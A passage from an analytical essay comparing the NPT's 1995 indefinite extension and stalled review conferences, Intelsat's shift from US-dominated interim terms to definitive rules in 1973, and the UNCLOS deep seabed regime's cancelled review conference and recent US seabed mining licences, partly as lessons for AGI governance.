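| Systematic and progressive reductions | The United States and Russia made deep cuts, but New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026 |
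| A Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists |
| A review conference every five years | The parties have kept roughly to the schedule, but most conferences have ended without agreement |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty does not recognise four of the nine (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) as nuclear-weapon states.

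However, the critics assume that the deadline would have secured more disarmament if the non-nuclear states had kept it, and there is less evidence for that. In its first 25 years, when the treaty had a deadline, there was no comprehensive test ban, and the review conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended without agreement. Some concessions also came after the treaty became permanent in 1995, when states could no longer threaten to let it expire. In August of that year the United States committed itself to a test ban with no exception for small explosions, and France, facing worldwide protests, accepted the same standard. In 2000 the nuclear powers agreed to 13 practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Du Preez credits the 2000 agreement to a coalition of middle powers, broad non-aligned support and an American delegation that was willing to negotiate.

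The nuclear powers kept few of their promises, whether or not those promises had a deadline. States can use their leverage at a single conference to win a promise, but they need some way to penalise a breach later. Rolling periods that each required a vote to extend the treaty might have given them one, because each extension could have depended on how the nuclear powers had behaved since the last. Automatic renewal would have given them much less power to penalise a breach, because a majority would have had to vote to end the treaty, and most non-nuclear states wanted it to survive.

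### The review conferences since 1995

The stronger review process was supposed to replace the lost deadline. Canada's slogan for the bargain was "permanence with accountability" (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). Yet only two of the six review conferences since 1995, in 2000 and 2010, have agreed on a substantive outcome. The 2010 conference adopted 22 actions on disarmament.

The last three review conferences have all failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and that Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Review conferences work by consensus, so one state can prevent an outcome. A nuclear power can therefore veto an assessment of its own conduct, although it had no veto over the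 treaty's extension.

The conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026 had poor prospects. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that its final preparatory meeting ended without agreement even on an agenda. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the American and Iranian delegations clashed from the start. The United States insisted that the final document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

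Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional dispute, and concludes that these meetings should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is more pessimistic and suggests that something else might have broken the talks if Iran had not.

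The drafting of the text in 2026 supports the second view. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle was the non-nuclear states' main answer to the charge that they had made the inequality permanent in 1995. The conference still could not agree on the remaining text, which Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls "a very modest outcome document".

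The draft would also have set aside time at the next conference to discuss the nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct. According to Chatham House, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this. The next review conference is due in 2031. The treaty remains in force for its 191 parties, and the five nuclear powers lose no legal rights when a review fails. Rauf and Johnson suggested in 1995 that conferences record where the parties disagreed instead of requiring them all to approve one account. That would have stopped a single state from suppressing criticism, though the critics would still have had no way to enforce it.

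### The risk of letting the treaty lapse

Defenders of the 1995 decision reply that an expiring treaty would have encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. If a government knows that its neighbour's promise may lapse in 15 years, it has a reason to prepare its own weapons programme, and those preparations then alarm the neighbour. Suppliers would also hesitate to sell reactors and fuel to a country whose obligations might end before the reactor wore out. South Africa's foreign minister told the conference that even a fixed-period extension was unacceptable, because his country had given up its weapons believing that the treaty would protect it.

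Du Preez adds that under a 25-year rollover the parties would have had to decide on a new period at the 2022 conference, months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and might have been unable to agree. This is a serious objection to rolling periods that require a positive vote, but it is weaker because Article X(2) requires only a majority, whereas Russia could block the 2022 final document because that required consensus. If the periods had renewed automatically, the treaty would have continued without any agreement unless a majority voted to stop it.

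A deeper problem for the critics is that expiry would have hurt the non-nuclear states more than the nuclear powers. In the earlier example of the sensor agency, Arden's extra votes came from the treaty and would have disappeared with it. The nuclear powers, by contrast, had built their weapons before the NPT existed and would have kept them if it lapsed. They would have lost the barrier against new nuclear states, which the United States in particular valued highly, so the threat of expiry carried some weight. But the non-nuclear states would have lost the same barrier without having arsenals of their own to fall back on. Many would have been reluctant to carry out the threat, and the nuclear powers knew it. Each non-nuclear state can still withdraw on three months' notice under Article X(1) if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though it would face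 the same danger.

A deadline only on the nuclear powers' privilege would have avoided much of this risk. In 1994 the non-aligned states asked for a target date for eliminating all nuclear weapons, which would have left the ban on new nuclear states in place. The nuclear powers rejected every timetable for disarmament as unrealistic. In 1995 they accepted a target date for only one disarmament goal, the test ban, which was also the only one on which negotiators finished a treaty. Those negotiations were already well advanced, so the target date doesn't fully explain their success.

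## Intelsat: an interim agreement that reduced American control

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed an interim agreement in 1964 that gave the United States a majority of the votes, and they promised to negotiate definitive terms about five years later. The talks took longer than planned, but from 1973 the United States could cast no more than 40 percent of the votes, and the American company that managed the network had to hand over the job within six years. The permanent members of the Security Council and the nuclear powers have never accepted a comparable loss of control under the UN Charter and the NPT, respectively.

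### Why the United States shared its lead

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes copying parts of Intelsat for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work people do. In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites, and it had the money and technology to build a global system alone. According to the paper, it chose partners instead because the government wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and hoped that a network serving poor countries would spread American influence there, at the expense of both communism and the former colonial powers. Officials also expected that if they did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a private system for rich countries only.

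Another reason was practical, since a satellite can carry a call to another country only if that country has a ground station. Foreign governments therefore had to build stations or let Americans build them. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), the United States also hoped that other developed countries would share the costs.

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 to represent the United States in the new system. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of its shares and the general public the rest. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the other countries signed the interim agreement, which made Comsat the manager of the whole network.

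European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They bargained instead for access to American know-how and a say in how the network was run. Under the 1964 terms, members could use inventions from jointly financed contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites, and everything to do with rockets was excluded. These terms therefore did little to help a member build and launch an independent system, and the United States kept most of its material advantage.

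### The voting rules of 1964

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee made Intelsat's main decisions. Each member's votes equalled its quota, which also set its share of costs and ownership. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

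The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists the original quotas. The United States had 61 votes out of 100. European members together had 30.5, including 8.4 for the United Kingdom and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan shared the other 8.5.

When a new country joined, every existing quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. The founders would therefore keep at least 83 percent of the votes, and the United States, which started with 61 percent, would keep at least about 50.6 percent. MacAskill and Hadshar give an initial share of 60.1 percent and a floor of 50.5 percent. But 83 percent of 60.1 is just under half, so the annex's figure of 61 percent fits better with their conclusion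 that the United States had a guaranteed majority.

Routine matters needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win those alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges and the committee's own rules of procedure. For these, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. If 60 days passed without agreement, the margin fell to 8.5 for certain decisions about the first satellites, such as their budgets, contracts and launches.

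| Members in favour | Votes | With a margin of 12.5 (73.5 needed) | With a margin of 8.5 (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and United Kingdom | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, United Kingdom and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
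| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could never be outvoted, but it always needed the support of at least two other members for an important decision. If the Europeans voted together, they could block any decision that required the 12.5-vote margin, because the other members besides the United States held only 8.5 votes. After 60 days, the United States could overcome united European opposition on the early satellites if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. MacAskill and Hadshar report that in practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

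Europe's collective veto would also weaken as Intelsat grew, because the margins stayed fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 votes the United States needed. The Europeans therefore had good reason to want different rules later.

Comsat's role as manager gave the United States further influence. The company prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose most contractors. It needed the committee's approval only for contracts above $500,000.

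### The promise to renegotiate

The United States wanted a deal quickly, so it negotiated first with a small group of developed countries and expected poorer countries to accept its terms afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar describe the promise of later talks as the concession the United States made to get such a fast agreement on such favourable terms. Both sides expected the definitive terms to favour the United States less.

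The promise also let the negotiators postpone their hardest dispute. The Europeans wanted any member to be free to launch a separate system if its national interest required one, while the United States insisted on a single global network. Schwartz reports that the talks stalled on this point. To reach agreement, the negotiators endorsed a single system in the preamble, assured each other orally that they would not build rival systems, and agreed to reopen the question in about five years.

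Article IX required the committee to report on possible definitive arrangements by 1 January 1969, after which the United States had three months to convene a conference. The members promised to "seek to ensure" that the new terms would enter into force by 1 January 1970. Article IX also required the new terms to protect members' investments, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), and give all parties an opportunity to help determine general policy. The United States therefore could not propose an arrangement that left smaller members without any voice.

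But the members had only promised to try, and the default outcome favoured the United States. Under Article XV, the interim agreement would "remain in effect until the entry into force of the definitive arrangements", however long that took. COMSAT (1969) read the article this way in a draft paper for the American delegation, dated the day before the conference opened. Schwartz writes that the agreement was limited to five years, but that refers to the planned date for new talks, not an expiry date. If the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and Comsat would have continued to manage the network.

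A dissatisfied member could leave on three months' notice after paying what it owed, including a share of the future costs of existing contracts. It would lose its votes and its role in running the only global network, although it might still try to buy services.

### The negotiations of 1969 to 1971

The committee submitted its report in December 1968, and the first conference met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969. By then the argument for a single system was weaker than in 1964. Planners had once thought that a global network might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which many countries would have had to pay for and coordinate. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, showed in 1965 that satellites in a much higher orbit could stay above one point on the Earth, and three of those could cover the globe. A group of countries could now realistically plan a regional system.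 Schwartz adds that the United States undermined its own position by proposing separate domestic satellites, which made the Europeans more insistent.

The Europeans had tried to present a common position since the first talks. The American delegation took this seriously enough to prepare a separate position paper on the consensus reached in CETS, the European body for coordinating satellite policy, according to the contents list of *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

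Delegates also had to decide how to replace the interim agreement, because the 1964 text did not specify how new terms would take effect. The agenda in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) included the question of whether this required unanimity. A unanimity rule would have let any member keep the interim terms in force by vetoing the new ones.

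The first conference produced no agreement. A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to reduce the number of competing proposals. A second conference met in February and March 1970, after the target date had passed. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. Under the 1964 rules, these two countries were among the partners the United States would have needed to overcome a European bloc, so their willingness to mediate probably made it harder for the Americans to hold out.

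The final conference opened on 14 April 1971. It could amend the unresolved parts of the draft by a two-thirds majority. If each delegation had one vote, as is usual at such conferences, the United States on its own could not block a clause. The delegates agreed on a text in May and opened it for signature in August.

The United States still had a veto over the whole package. The new agreement needed the approval of two-thirds of the interim parties, including parties that held two-thirds of the quotas, and the members other than the United States together held less than half. A two-thirds majority could therefore shape the terms but not impose them on the United States. The required states had joined by December 1972, and the new terms entered into force on 12 February 1973, about three years late. The interim terms, including the American majority, applied until then.

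### The terms in force from 1973

The new rules appear in United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | Interim terms of 1964 | Definitive terms in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Quotas estimated from telephone traffic | Each member's actual use of Intelsat's satellites |
| Largest possible vote | 61 for the United States at first, never less than about 50.6 | 40 percent for any one governor |
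| Important decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 in some cases | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
| Manager | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat for six years, then an international staff |
| Separate international systems | Ruled out by the members' understanding | Possible after consultation |

A Board of Governors with about 20 seats replaced the interim committee. A governor with more than 40 percent of the votes had to give up the excess, which the other governors divided equally. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority if it held 40 percent, but it no longer had a veto, because the board could also act if all but three governors agreed, regardless of their voting shares. To block a decision reliably, the United States needed at least three other governors on its side.

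Votes also changed automatically with each member's use of the network, so a country whose traffic grew would gain votes without having to reopen the agreement. This reduced the risk of institutional lock-in more dependably than another conference would have, although it still favoured countries with a lot of traffic. To help smaller users, the agreement allowed up to five extra governors for regional groups of at least five members, however small their combined share. It also created an Assembly of Parties in which each state had one vote. The Assembly could amend the agreement and confirm the head of the organisation, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations.

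The amendment rule also dealt with legal lock-in. An amendment approved by the Assembly entered into force once two-thirds of the states had ratified it, if those states held two-thirds of the investment shares, or once 85 percent of the states had ratified it, regardless of their shares. It then bound every member that stayed. No single member could block an amendment that nearly everyone else wanted, as a permanent member of the Security Council can under the UN Charter.

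Under its new contract, Comsat would remain manager only until February 1979, six years after the agreement entered into force. The board had to recommend a permanent structure within four years, the Assembly had to adopt one within five, and an international Director General had to take over supervision before the contract ended. The members did not need to agree again on whether Comsat should leave, because the contract would expire. The fixed end date was a stronger safeguard than the 1964 renegotiation clause, and the other members secured it at the renegotiation that the clause had provided for.

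The dispute over separate systems ended in a compromise. The preamble still gave a single global network as the aim, but a member that wanted a separate international system now only had to consult the Assembly. The Assembly would assess whether the system was technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but its findings were recommendations. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, treat the promise not to cause such harm as a real commitment, though they acknowledge that the United States had secured stronger protection against competitors in 1964. Rein had been a senior State Department official while governments were finishing and ratifying the new terms.

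### Why the United States accepted less

Like Arden in the sensor example, the United States could have kept its votes by refusing to agree. MacAskill and Hadshar's explanation is that it had expected from the start to give up its dominant position in return for a quick agreement in 1964. This helps to explain why the result did not shock Washington, but states often fail to keep their promises when the time comes, as the nuclear powers did after 1995.

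By 1971, regional satellite systems had become feasible, which made a European threat to build one more believable than in 1964. A decline in American technology does not convincingly explain the reduced American control by itself, because no rival was ready to replace Intelsat in 1971. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and Intersputnik, the competing organisation that the Soviet Union launched in 1971, remained small.

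A better explanation is that the United States depended on its partners more than Arden did. It could have kept its formal majority, but it could not make other countries build ground stations, send their traffic through Intelsat or join with enthusiasm. It had also founded the network largely to win goodwill, which it would have damaged by keeping an agreement that everyone had called interim. European unity added to this pressure, since the Americans couldn't easily settle with only a few of the Europeans.

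The United States could also make these concessions without losing much. The headquarters stayed in Washington, and Comsat kept its management contract for six more years. Intelsat continued to buy equipment from whoever offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, which probably suited American manufacturers while they led the field. The American armed forces had their own satellites, and the agreement did not apply to systems built solely for national security. The United States gave up control of a commercial service it could still use, whereas limits on the veto or on nuclear weapons would have affected what governments see as their basic security.

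The two-thirds rule mattered less than these incentives, since the agreement could not enter into force without American approval. The rule may have helped by forcing the United States to choose between the whole package and no agreement, rather than letting it reject the clauses it disliked one at a time.

### Competition and privatisation

The United States later turned against the single network it had once defended. In November 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that the national interest required international satellite systems separate from Intelsat. In July 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, conditionally approved private systems. At first their operators could sell services such as private corporate networks but could not connect to the public telephone system. The consultation procedure that the Europeans had sought for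 their own regional systems now also applied to American companies' proposals.

The FCC had earlier protected Intelsat by requiring American carriers to activate one satellite circuit for every undersea cable circuit they wanted to use. Rein and Frank report that it dropped this rule and let investors build as many cables as they liked. The 1971 voting rules could not prevent such decisions, which concerned what the United States allowed outside Intelsat. The terms had reduced American control inside the organisation, but the United States still controlled access to its own market, probably the most important one.

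Regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat competed with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) reports that by 2000 Intelsat owned only 19 of more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit. That year, the US Congress mandated Intelsat's privatisation in the ORBIT Act. Katkin also found pressure for change inside the organisation. The members transferred the satellites to a private company in 2001, and private investors bought the company's fleet for $5 billion in 2005.

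Poorer countries had more reason than rich ones to worry about this. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor countries too. MacAskill and Hadshar think prices there would otherwise have been much higher. This arrangement depended on the support of rich members, who needed Intelsat less once they had alternatives. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to win friends with satellite services.

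### What remained for poorer countries

The members kept a small treaty organisation, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to make sure that the private company continued to connect every country. ITSO owns no satellites and relies on legal and political pressure. The company signed contracts with countries that depended heavily on its network, promising to maintain service at rates no higher than before privatisation.

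Katkin was fairly optimistic in 2005. The company still served every country, and he thought that its obligations would survive bankruptcy and that American law would protect the service from political interference. He also considered the possibility that ITSO would close in 2013.

ITSO still had 149 member states in 2025, but it was much weaker than Katkin had hoped. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), a paper for one of its working groups, describes a long dispute over ITSO's funding, which the company was supposed to negotiate in good faith. By ITSO's account, the company instead chose an arbitrary amount below the approved budget. ITSO began the arbitration process in late 2019. The company's bankruptcy proceedings then prevented a final judgment, and some member states had to lend ITSO money to keep it running.

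The paper also notes that the contract protecting the most dependent countries is no longer in force. Katkin expected this guarantee to last through bankruptcy, but it had ended within about 20 years, and the body meant to enforce it depended on the company for its budget. This does not prove that those countries lost service, since they may have had other satellites or cables by then, and the paper gives only one side of the dispute.

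Poorer countries gained more influence in 1973, when each state received a vote in the Assembly of the organisation that owned the satellites. They still vote in ITSO's Assembly, but their votes no longer give them any control over the network. ITSO hopes for a better relationship with SES, the Luxembourg satellite operator that agreed in 2024 to buy Intelsat. It wants a minimum level of funding and a cheaper way to settle disputes, but it cannot change the main contract without the company's consent.

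## The deep seabed regime: a review conference cancelled before it was due

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set out a system for mining the deep ocean floor and required a conference to review it fifteen years after commercial mining began. No single state could veto changes, because three-quarters of the parties could eventually impose them on the rest. The United States refused to join, partly because of this review clause. In 1994, before any commercial mining had begun, governments dropped the clause to win over the industrial states. The United States still has not joined, and since 2025 it has been moving to license seabed mining on its own.

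### Sharing minerals that few states could reach

Part XI of the convention (United Nations, 1982) governs "the Area", the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and declares it the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority, to which every party belongs, controls mining there on everyone's behalf. The Area's best-known minerals are in polymetallic nodules, potato-like rocks that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

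Without further rules, the few states with deep-sea technology could have taken the best sites before anyone else could compete. The convention therefore gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, and required the parties to finance one mine for it. Any other applicant had to propose a site large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would reserve one part for the Enterprise or developing countries.

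Contractors also had to supply their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. A contractor could use someone else's technology only if the owner promised in writing to supply it to the Enterprise on the same terms. Intelsat's members had shared only inventions from contracts they had financed jointly, so this was a much more direct attempt to prevent material lock-in. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

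### Article 155 step by step

Article 155 tied the review to the start of mining rather than to a calendar date:

1. The clock would start on 1 January of the year in which commercial production began under a plan approved by the Authority.
2. Fifteen years later the Assembly, where each party has one vote, would have to convene a review conference.
3. The conference would try to agree on changes by consensus.
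4. If it had not agreed after five years, it would have another 12 months in which three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments.
5. The amendments would bind every party 12 months after three-quarters of them had ratified.

If mining had started in 2000, the conference would have opened in 2015, and an amendment adopted over a minority's objections could not have taken effect before 2021. The conference would have examined whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole, whether anyone had monopolised the Area, and whether miners had exploited the reserved sites as fully as the others. It would have had to preserve the common heritage principle, the Authority and the ban on claims of sovereignty, and its amendments could not have affected rights under existing contracts.

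The fifth step departed from the general rule of treaty law that an amendment does not bind a state that has not accepted it. It also gave no state a veto like the one the five permanent members of the Security Council hold over amendments under Article 109 of the UN Charter. An outvoted party could still leave the convention on one year's notice, about as long as the delay before an amendment took effect, but it would lose its right to sponsor new mines.

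Ordinary amendments to the mining rules could also bind parties that had not ratified them, once three-quarters of all parties had. But the Authority's Council first had to approve them by consensus, so a formal objection from one member could block them. Until the review conference met, the Council and the Assembly also had to ensure that no amendment prejudiced the mining system. Article 155 therefore mattered mainly because it let a large majority change the system without the Council's consent.

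The default outcome was less radical. If the conference could not reach either consensus or a three-quarters majority, the existing rules would simply continue.

### Objections in Washington

In January 1982, during the negotiations, President Ronald Reagan listed the conditions on which the United States would accept the seabed rules. He called for a decision-making role that reflected states' interests and financial contributions, and for assured access to the minerals for qualified companies (Reagan Library, 1982). He also ruled out amendments that took effect before each participating country had approved them, which in the United States required a Senate vote. In the version published by The American Presidency Project, he added that the convention should not fund national liberation movements or require companies to transfer private technology.

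Other industrial countries shared many of these concerns. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-9*, they and the United States supported the convention apart from its rules on seabed mining. Reagan said in 1983 that the United States would not sign the convention, but would regard its provisions on traditional uses of the oceans as a fair balance of interests.

The United States objected to binding amendments partly on constitutional grounds, because a conference could have changed American treaty obligations without a Senate vote. It probably also objected because it could reasonably expect developing countries, a large majority of the world's states, to use the conference to move the system further in their favour. The commercial argument was weaker because Article 155 protected existing contracts, though a company planning its second or third mine could not have known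 which rules would apply.

The United States had accepted at Intelsat that an amendment could bind it without its consent, but there it had a large share of the votes on the governing board and had designed much of the system. Under the 1982 convention it would have had one vote in the Assembly and faced new duties to finance and equip a competitor.

### What the 1994 agreement removed

The UN Secretary-General held informal consultations on Part XI from 1990 to 1994, which produced the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. States adopted it in July 1994, less than four months before the convention entered into force. The agreement rewrote much of the mining system. States must read it and Part XI as a single instrument, and the agreement prevails where the two conflict. Any state that now joins the convention automatically accepts the agreement as well.

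The agreement could not enter into force without the consent of at least seven of the states linked to early investment in seabed mining, five of them developed, so the other parties could not adopt a new bargain that these states rejected. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) records that states applied it provisionally from 16 November 1994 and that it entered into force on 28 July 1996.

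| | Convention of 1982 | With the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the mining system | Compulsory conference 15 years after production begins | Optional review at any time, if the Council recommends it |
| Amendment without the Council's approval | Possible after five years of failed talks at the conference | Impossible |
| Effect on parties that do not ratify | Bound once three-quarters of the parties ratify | The same |
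| Mining technology | Contractors must supply it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gains it through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | The parties must finance one | No duty to finance any |
| Production limits | A temporary ceiling based on demand for nickel | None |

Section 4 of the agreement set aside the paragraphs of Article 155 that fixed the review conference's date, procedure and three-quarters vote. The remaining paragraphs mostly limit change, by requiring any amendment to preserve certain principles and by protecting existing contracts.

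In place of the conference, the Assembly may review the same questions whenever the Council recommends it, but it is not required to. The Council, on which the agreement reserved a seat for the United States, would have to approve any resulting amendment by consensus. An amendment can still bind a party that has not ratified it, but only if no Council member formally objected.

Governments had therefore renegotiated the founding terms, but well before the planned date and in favour of the strongest states. The industrial countries could do without the convention's mining rules more easily than the Authority could do without their money and companies. Developing countries gave up the review conference, the financing and the duty to transfer technology in return for a regime that the industrial countries might join. This partly worked, because the agreement entered into force in 1996, which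 required at least five developed investor states to join. Russia abstained when the General Assembly adopted the agreement, objecting that the terms for early investors favoured the United States.

### Seats and blocking votes on the Council

The Council has 36 members, whom the Assembly elects from five groups.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2 percent of world consumption or net imports of the relevant minerals |
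| Investors | 4 | Chosen from the eight parties that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters from mines on land, including at least two developing countries |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing countries, such as those with large populations, no coast or few resources |
| Regions | 18 | States chosen for geographical balance, with at least one from each of five regions |

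Members of the International Seabed Authority's Council serve for four years, and half the seats come up for election every two years. Members can stand again at once, unlike the elected members of the UN Security Council, so rotation is much less strict. The 1994 agreement makes rotation the general rule when a group has more candidates than seats, but lets the states in that group decide how to apply it. A group could in principle agree that its largest members should nearly always serve.

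Most of the criteria depend on current facts, so a country that becomes a major importer or investor can qualify for a seat, and one that falls behind can lose its claim. The exception is a consumer seat reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force in 1994, if it wishes to take it. That state was the United States, which would keep its claim even if another economy overtook it. The NPT's 1967 cutoff for nuclear tests fixed the list of nuclear-weapon states in a similar way.

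The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one "chamber" can block them. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber of four, and the developing countries from the Council's last two groups form another. When all 36 members vote, 13 votes against a proposal defeat it, but so do the votes of three investors. The same rule applies to a recommendation that the Assembly hold a review.

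Supporters of American membership have emphasized these rules. Ken Adelman, who had urged allies to reject the convention in 1982 on Reagan's behalf, later backed ratification and wrote that the permanent seat came with "veto power", as quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*. The United States would have a veto over amendments and the Authority's mining regulations, because both require consensus in the Council. On most other matters, it would need two allies in its chamber to block a decision.

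Individual mining applications have a different default. If the Authority's expert commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save an application that every other member opposes. If the Council does not act within a set period, usually 60 days, the plan passes automatically. A state whose company wants to mine can also require the Council to finish its regulations within two years, and if the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider a pending application.

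### The five-yearly review

The 1994 agreement left in place Article 154, which requires the Assembly to review every five years how the seabed regime has worked in practice. Unlike the cancelled conference, this review follows a schedule that does not depend on mining.

The review gives the Assembly little power over the distribution of votes, though. The Assembly can take measures, or recommend that other bodies take them, only under the existing procedures and only to improve how the regime operates. It could use the review to propose better working methods or more frequent meetings, but changing the Council's groups or chambers would still require a formal amendment, which needs consensus in the Council. The duty to review has also not been enough to get the Authority's main unfinished task done. More than 30 years after the convention entered into force, the Authority had still not completed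 its rules for commercial mining, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026).

### American licences outside the regime

The United States had an alternative to the convention before the convention existed. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters, which the United States regards as a freedom of the high seas. ASIL Insights (2025) describes the act as part of an older "reciprocating states regime", under which several industrial countries recognised one another's licences.

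In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up these licences. ASIL Insights reports that the order's passages on international waters appear to have followed lobbying by The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose American subsidiary then applied. The company also has a subsidiary that explores the seabed under the Authority's rules, sponsored by the small island state of Nauru.

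In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, as The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes. The company's combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Its first request covered about 25,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In May, NOAA certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Certification allows an environmental review to begin but is not a licence. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued in September, claiming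 that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see.

By November 2026, NOAA had not issued a commercial mining permit under the new policy. The Metals Company expected a decision on certifying its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A senior NOAA official told an industry conference that the first permit would follow within 12 months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

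A Mongabay analysis, republished in The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), found that companies had sought or received American rights to areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone equal to about half of what the Authority had designated there for mining. Most of the applications came within 18 months, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some of the areas overlap with the Authority's existing contracts, and others with sites it holds in reserve to benefit developing countries. American permits could therefore undercut one of the main protections for poorer states that survived the 1994 agreement.

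The Authority maintains that American permits may infringe its control of the Area, according to Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026). Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reports that the Authority's Council told the expert commission to continue an inquiry into companies that bypass the regime, with a full report expected in July 2026. But the Authority has little direct power over the United States, which is only a non-voting observer, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* notes.

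The American option still has practical limits. Investors risk lawsuits and competing claims to the same site. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) adds that The Metals Company may need processing plants overseas. Any host country that had joined the convention would have to decide whether to accept metal mined outside its rules.

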